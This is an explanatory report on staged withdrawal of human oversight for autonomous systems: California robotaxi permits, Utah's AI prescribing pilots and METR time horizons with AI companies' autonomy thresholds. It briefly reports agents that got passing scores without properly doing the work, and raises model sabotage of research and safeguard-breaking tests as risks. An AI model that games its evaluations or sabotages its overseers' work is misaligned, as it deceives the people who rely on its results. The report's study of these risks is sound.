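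Testing without a driver requires more evidence, and so does deployment. These are the main differences for ordinary cars:

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles already driven on public roads | None | 50,000 with a driver | 50,000 more without one |
| Who can help the car | A test driver in the seat | Remote staff | Remote staff |
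| May the company charge passengers? | No | No | Yes, if the Public Utilities Commission also agrees |
| How long the permit lasts | Two years | Two years | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

Vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 miles at each stage, though the company may drive up to 400,000 of those miles outside California. The miles must cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate, such as particular streets, speeds and weather, so miles driven in sunny suburbs do not qualify a car for a foggy city centre. A company that holds a permit for testing without a driver must also keep its permit for testing with one.

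Before removing the driver, the company must set up a communication link with remote staff, monitor it continuously and explain what the car will do if the link fails. The rules distinguish two remote jobs. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or advice, such as confirming that it may cross a junction, while the car drives itself. A *remote driver* steers and brakes from elsewhere and must meet stricter requirements, including a driving record like a test driver's.

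The company also writes a plan that tells police, fire and ambulance crews how to approach the car, disable it, cut it open and tow it away. Since July 2026, applicants for driverless permits for ordinary cars have had to promise that remote staff will answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

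### What 50,000 miles can show

Fifty thousand miles is too short a distance to show that a car rarely injures people. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where its driverless taxis operate. At that rate, a human driver would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. If crashes occur independently, the chance of having none is *e*^(−0.19), or about 83%. A driver with five times that crash rate would still have about a 39% chance of having none.

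The DMV therefore needs evidence from events that happen more often than injuries. Applicants must report hard braking and every time a test driver took over because of a system failure. Such a takeover counts even if a simulation suggests that the car would not have crashed. Takeovers are much better evidence than crashes of how the car would perform without a driver, because they include mistakes that the driver kept from causing a crash. A company may still report few takeovers because it did not classify some of the bad decisions its drivers corrected as system failures.

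The permit also covers later versions of the driving software. A company needs new approval to add a different type of road, expand its area, change its hours or raise its maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not to update the software. It must validate its updates, but it doesn't have to repeat the 50,000 miles, so it may have driven them with software that its cars no longer use.

### Suspension and the 2026 revision

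The DMV can suspend a permit if a company breaks the rules, ignores requests for information or creates an unreasonable risk. It normally gives 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit. It can act immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", and can immediately suspend a deployment permit if the company has misrepresented safety information.

California distinguished between cars with and without drivers before the current rules. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), companies that wanted to run cars without a driver needed a link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. Those rules did not cover autonomous trucks.

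The California DMV announced the revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The revision admits heavy vehicles, sets standards for remote staff, lets police cite a company for its car's traffic violations, and widens reporting of system failures and stranded cars. It also lets the DMV limit a company's fleet, area or hours without suspending its permit.

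One of these limits is an order to put a test driver or other support person back in the car. This resembles the result in *Edwards*, where the defendant's trial could go ahead as long as a lawyer conducted the defence. Such an order is practical for a small test fleet, but a company with hundreds of driverless taxis might not have enough trained drivers.

### The Public Utilities Commission

The DMV decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may use them to carry paying passengers. The commission has its own pilot and deployment programmes. For driverless service, it requires a passenger safety plan, which might explain how a rider can reach customer support or leave a stranded car. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's revision left these requirements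 unchanged.

Neither agency has to limit a fleet to the number of cars a city can handle. In 2023 the commission let Waymo start commercial driverless service in San Francisco with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. Three city agencies objected in San Francisco's *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144*, partly because the commission had not required Waymo to report how often its cars obstructed the streets.

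The commission now counts *stoppage events*, in which a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The DMV has a narrower category, *vehicle immobilisation*, for a car stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away. If a car blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then continues after a remote assistant replies, that would be a stoppage event but not an immobilisation.

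### Waymo and Tesla

Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers in the same places, using police crash records. The human figures leave out motorways, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

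| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 it would have expected from human drivers. The comparison is imperfect because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the figures for all injuries but not in the other two rows, where the missing human crashes would make its advantage look smaller than it is. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

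This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars can drive more safely with nobody in the driver's seat than human drivers do. But remote assistants were available during those miles, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform without any human help. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a stationary car delays an ambulance.

Tesla sells a level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. The DMV's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes level 2 systems, so customers can use it without Tesla obtaining a driverless permit. At the start of 2026, Tesla held California's permit for testing with a driver, but not the permits for driverless testing or deployment.

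In January 2026, the Public Utilities Commission was considering what companies should tell passengers about level 2 and whether to restrict words such as "robotaxi". It used Tesla as its example of "a drivered vehicle offering an AV/driverless feature". Waymo (2026) replied that companies should not call a level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Waymo competes with Tesla, but the distinction also matters for interpreting safety records, because a low crash rate with Tesla's supervised system partly reflects the drivers who corrected it.

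### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco complained in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) about cars that stopped unexpectedly and stayed where they were. City records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours. On October 2, a Cruise car caused much worse harm by moving after it had stopped.

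A human driver hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Then it tried to pull over. According to the DMV's suspension order, it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again, with the woman still beneath it.

Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Clearing the lane usually makes sense after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and acknowledged in its report to federal regulators that its software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay still.

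A good fallback usually includes clearing the lane. The current deployment rules require companies to explain how a failing car will move a safe distance from traffic "to the extent practicable". But to determine whether to move or stay put, the car first has to identify what has happened, and a crash may prevent it from doing so. A company with few crashes in its test miles has little evidence of how reliably its cars respond correctly after one.

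On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Among other reasons, it cited an unreasonable risk to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially showing officials the footage of the car pulling over. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver. Because the permits were separate, the DMV could treat the company as unfit to operate without drivers but still fit to test with them.

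### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

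Waymo's later filing to the Public Utilities Commission gives a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m. requests were far above the usual level and replies were slow, so some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

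Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo said that some of these stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, and that after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

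A stalled car can do harm even if it eventually drives on. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a commission conference in January, Waymo acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

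City staff could not easily reach anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The 30-second rule now forbids such a delay. The California DMV had opened its proposed rules to formal public comment in April 2025. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that a later comment period closed two days before the power cut, so the revision was not simply a response to the outage.

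Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports him. The cars sent requests for help in uncertain situations, as Waymo intended, but the company did not have enough people to answer every request promptly.

### How remote help runs out

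As an example with invented figures, suppose a company has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, and each request takes a minute to answer. The assistants can handle 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours, for a total of 400 an hour, and the cars rarely wait long.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet of 800 would send 2,400 requests an hour, four times the 600 that the assistants can handle, so a queue forms. At 600 requests an hour, the assistants take 80 minutes to help every car once. Each car drives for 20 of those minutes and waits for the other 60, so about three quarters of the fleet is standing still at any moment.

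The assistants in this example are as good at the job as before, and each reply may be correct, but it arrives an hour late. The number of staff a company needs depends on how many cars might need help at once, and a power cut causes the same difficulty for hundreds of cars at the same time. The threshold formula for Claude Code used an average catch rate, which would miss this problem if the average were taken on normal days.

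An outage can also weaken the other fallbacks. The December outage affected Waymo's own facilities as well as the traffic lights, and congested streets would have slowed any crew sent to collect a car. Smith noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have had to free certain cars before the rest could move. A company that counts remote staff, recovery crews and depots as three separate safeguards will overestimate its protection if one event can disable all of them.

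The DMV's rules deal with only part of this problem. A company must describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the requirements for those assistants set no minimum number per car and no maximum time for answering a car's request. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency crews. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

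Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Waymo dealt with the shortage of human help partly by letting cars proceed without confirmation more often. That is reasonable if the assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead. Waymo could check this by counting how often the assistants said no, but its filing does not give that number.

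The change should help in another power cut, but a different emergency could create situations the cars still can't handle without help. After an earthquake, for instance, hundreds of them might encounter damaged roads at once. Smith also pointed out that if an outage brought down all wireless communication, the cars could not receive remote help, however many assistants were on duty.

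## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: doctors' review withdrawn in stages

Utah counts patients to decide when doctors can stop approving an AI system's prescriptions. California similarly requires a company to complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on October 5 that Utah had authorised an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of doctors' review. Doctronic's earlier Utah pilot only renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed.

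### How Utah sets the rules aside

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained in an article on the Doctronic pilot. Utah has not licensed any AI system, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a company to relax a state rule for a limited time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of these agreements is to gather evidence on whether the state should change the rule.

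Officials and Doctronic signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription, and makes a similar promise to the doctor whose name appears on the prescription. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them. The agreement lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

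### Renewing medicines with Doctronic

Doctronic's AI started renewing prescriptions in January 2026 for about 190 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient verifies their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

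In the original plan, a doctor would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and after that they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. Supervised operation, as defined here, mostly ends at the 251st patient, because renewals then reach the pharmacy before a doctor sees them. Pharmacists can still stop a renewal, and Doctronic has to tell them which ones came from the AI.

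With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before the AI can renew drugs in that group without a doctor's prior approval, and the office must also agree. A good record on allergy tablets therefore no longer helps the AI qualify to renew blood thinners.

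### What the first five months showed

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and doctors were still approving every renewal. Doctronic had analysed cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

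Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had held back. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would hold back about 65 of those, and neither doctor would approve about 22.

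The difference between 91% and 97% agreement with doctors matters because the state uses agreement rates to decide when a pilot can advance. Nolla needs 95% agreement, while the Utah Department of Commerce requires a pilot that refills psychiatric medicines to exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000. Getting a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the renewals the first doctor approved.

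The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so if a patient's latest kidney test was missing from the file, the doctor and the AI could make the same mistake.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Pharmacy records do not reliably contain test results or hospital notes, which are most useful for long-term conditions like those in the pilot. But the office argued that doctors and pharmacists often renew medicines with equally little information. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or speak to a clinician. That may be a fair standard for access to care, but it means that a high agreement rate is only evidence that the AI uses the file much as a doctor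 would, not that the file is adequate.

The AI also referred 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Tuning would make some of the existing evidence less relevant, because the AI would renew the kinds of prescriptions it used to refer to doctors.

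### The doctors' objections

In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Nolan (2026) reported warnings from physicians and the American Medical Association within days of the launch. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

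State officials refused the next day. They wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it did not answer the board's concern about an AI system renewing medicines without a doctor's approval. Similarly, a finding that Edwards could stand trial with a lawyer did not settle whether he could defend himself. On the board's concern about unsupervised renewals, the officials relied on the promise that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

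The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* makes the same distinction, arguing that current evidence may support supervised use of medical AI in selected settings but does not justify autonomous prescribing. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing framework with common standards for when such systems are ready to practise.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised two other concerns, according to TechTarget. She found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received.

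The state has acted on some of these criticisms. In May, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete a claim in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice, and stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200. The state has also removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from the list. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the office.

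### The Nolla acne pilot

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's because it has to assess a new patient and choose a treatment. Patients must be at least 18 and pay $4.99 a month. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The company says the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if one is appropriate.

For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.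 To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Several features of the pilot limit harm regardless of how well the AI performs. The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Patients who are pregnant or have severe acne are excluded, and the system must block them or refer them to a clinician. Patients can contact a doctor for free at any hour. Nolla must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours. Doctors then go back to approving every prescription, and the state can end the pilot.

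These limits make each mistake less harmful, which raises *t*, the tolerable share of mistakes in the formula used for Claude Code. They also make later review more useful, because a doctor who reads the file after a few days can still tell a patient with irritated skin to stop using a cream. If Doctronic's AI wrongly renewed a blood thinner, however, the patient might have a serious bleed before any doctor read the file.

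Some of the limits still depend on the AI's judgement or on what the patient reports. The system has to recognise severe acne in a photograph before it can exclude the case, and it may learn of a pregnancy only if the patient mentions it. The short drug list restricts what can be prescribed even when both are wrong, but it cannot prevent harm from a missed diagnosis. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, the cream might do no damage, but treatment for the cancer would be delayed.

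### What a clean record can show

Suppose that Nolla's AI treats 100 patients without a serious error. Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in each case, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 cases this gives 2.95%, and for 500 about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation.

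After 100 clean cases, the state could therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is not 5%, since a system with that rate would have a clean record less than 1% of the time. But the state could not conclude that the rate is below 1%. The next table shows how often systems with different error rates would pass.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
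|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A system that makes a serious error with one patient in 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of making none in its first 100 cases. Reviewing 500 cases would almost always reveal at least one error at that rate, but would do little to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. If 50,000 people later used the app, the higher rate would mean about 50 serious errors and the lower about five. It would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error to bring the 95% upper bound on the error rate down to 1 in 10,000.

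Whether a bound of 0.6% is good enough depends on the harm. It may be acceptable if the worst likely result is a painful rash, but not if six patients in every 1,000 could have a dangerous bleed.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every serious error. If doctors noticed only half of them, 100 apparently clean cases would give an upper bound of about 6%. The Claude Code trial showed that a reviewer's catch rate can be much lower than half, although doctors reading patient files may do better than testers reading commands.

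In Nolla's first stage, two doctors can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so an absence of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The agreement rate is more useful for predicting what the AI would do alone, because it includes the prescriptions the doctors refused. But 95% agreement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, which puts the upper bound on the true disagreement rate at about 10%. The rate also doesn't measure severity, so a dispute over the strength of a cream would count the same as a missed cancer.

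### Why later patients may differ

The bounds apply to later patients only if they resemble the earlier ones. In its memorandum, the state acknowledged an "unknown self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. People who try a new app in its first month may be healthier, or better at describing their symptoms, than those who join later because they cannot get an appointment. Some later users may have learned which answers lead to a prescription. Outside testers hired to attack Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses of this kind, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

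The companies also want to treat other kinds of patients. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hoped to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and said the company was exploring birth control. A record of treating 500 adults for acne would provide little evidence of how well the service would work for younger patients or for birth control.

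Even within the pilot, 100 patients may include very few difficult cases. If five of them take a medicine that reacts badly with the treatment, and the AI handles all five correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients is still 45%. The state also requires the AI never to miss a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to block or refer a patient. If no pregnant patient uses the app during the first stage, the AI could meet this requirement without ever applying the rule on pregnancy.

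A count of patients is therefore a poor test of competence without a record of what those patients required the AI to do. Regulators could test competence more quickly with prepared cases that include pregnancies, dangerous drug combinations and skin cancers that look like spots. Fadul said that Nolla had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The value of those tests depends on how many of the cases were difficult and who judged the answers. Utah now has independent auditors examine decision logs and try to break the pilots' safeguards, which could provide evidence of how the AI handles rare cases before a patient presents with one.

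In the third stage, doctors reviewing a monthly sample will find rare mistakes slowly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error each month. A 10% sample would include an error about one month in ten. Doctors would learn of an error sooner if the patient reported a side effect, but a patient whose cancer the AI had mistaken for acne might have nothing to report for months.

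## Time horizons and the AI companies' capability thresholds

Utah measures how well one AI system does one job. A company choosing an agent for software work in general can use a broader measure, the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of more than a day of human work, which a company might take as proof that an agent can work alone.

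### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find the 50% time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An agent then tries each task six times, and software scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success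 on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 27-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can safely work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace 27 hours of an employee's normal work, because the people METR timed were new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day. If the shop's engineer could merge the two sets of addresses in two hours but a freelancer would need ten, METR would count it as roughly a ten-hour task.

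*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

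That report's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours because too few tasks were hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because a human tester needs more than three working days for a single 27-hour attempt.

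Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model being measured. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than any particular model's horizon.

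According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, meaning the agent got a passing score without properly doing the work. METR's staff can find and rescore such runs, but a company that lets an agent work unsupervised would accept them as finished work.

### One curve, several thresholds

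The 50% mark is a convention, and the same curve gives a different horizon for every level of reliability. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

METR also reports 80% horizons. Metavert gives METR's May 2026 figures for public models as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. At 80% success there is one failure for every four successes, so (1/8)^*b* must equal 1/4, which makes *b* equal to 2/3. METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so the ratio may still be about eight for a model with a 27-hour horizon. For such a model, with *t* in hours,

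*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/27)^(2/3)).

On a one-hour task, (1/27)^(2/3) is 1/9, so the model succeeds 90% of the time. The ratio has varied between about four and ten across models, which gives the ranges in the last column.

| Success rate needed | Longest task, if the ratio is 8 | Longest task, for ratios from 10 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 3.4 hours | 2.7 to 6.8 hours |
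| 90% | 1 hour | 42 minutes to 3 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 12 to 85 minutes |
| 99% | 1.6 minutes | 47 seconds to 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 seconds | 1 second to 1.6 minutes |

If the curve is right, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 27 hours would take ten more doublings, or about three years at the November rate of progress if the curve keeps the same shape. Agents could then be useful under supervision on a certain kind of task for years before they were reliable enough to do it alone.

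The bottom rows of the table are much less certain than the top ones. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate, since even a perfect model could not reach 99% if the scoring software wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in 50.

The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. The formula above gives the 27-hour model a failure rate of 1.1% on two-minute tasks and 6.5% on half-hour tasks, but in Fithian's analysis the two should be nearly equally hard. The model's 99% horizon would then be below two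 minutes if it fails slightly more than 1% of the time across that range, and above half an hour if it fails slightly less.

### What a 50% success rate is good for

For supervised work, a 50% success rate can be enough. Suppose a task would take the shop's engineer 27 hours, and she can check the agent's attempt in two. If she lets the agent try once and does the task herself whenever it fails, she spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 27 = 15.5 hours, which saves her 11.5 hours. Without her check, all of the agent's results would go into use, and half would be faulty.

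This works only if she recognises failures. If she caught just 13.6% of the faulty results, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she would still use faulty results from 43% of all attempts.

Unsupervised work usually needs a much higher success rate, especially if the agent does a lot of it. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and does 100 tasks a week will fail at one a week on average. That may be acceptable if the agent is writing product descriptions, but not if it is changing customer records.

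A time horizon also doesn't measure how an agent fails. If one agent stops and reports that it cannot finish, and another guesses and deletes the wrong database, both have failed the task. The first may be safer to run unsupervised even if its horizon is shorter. In the formula used for Claude Code, *q* was the share of an agent's actions that were dangerous, which cannot be calculated from a time horizon.

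The average also hides differences between tasks. METR examined how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could use this pattern to identify the kinds of work its agent does reliably and end its review of those first. Retrying would help only with the mixed third.

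METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

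Companies' internal figures differ even more from METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data and similar data from Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for models of the same general ability. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

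Part of that gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index of ability, and researchers at a company sometimes ask for things nobody could do. But even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a shop that relied on METR's number would greatly overestimate what its agent could do.

### What the companies' frameworks measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. All three cover autonomy as well as dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For autonomy, they focus on whether AI could take over AI research, because each model might then help build a more capable successor faster than people could check it.

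| | Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Whether AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams; separately, whether a model that staff rely on heavily could sabotage their work | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Whether AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost |
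| What crossing triggers | A public account of the risk and the safeguards | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group, with oversight by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |

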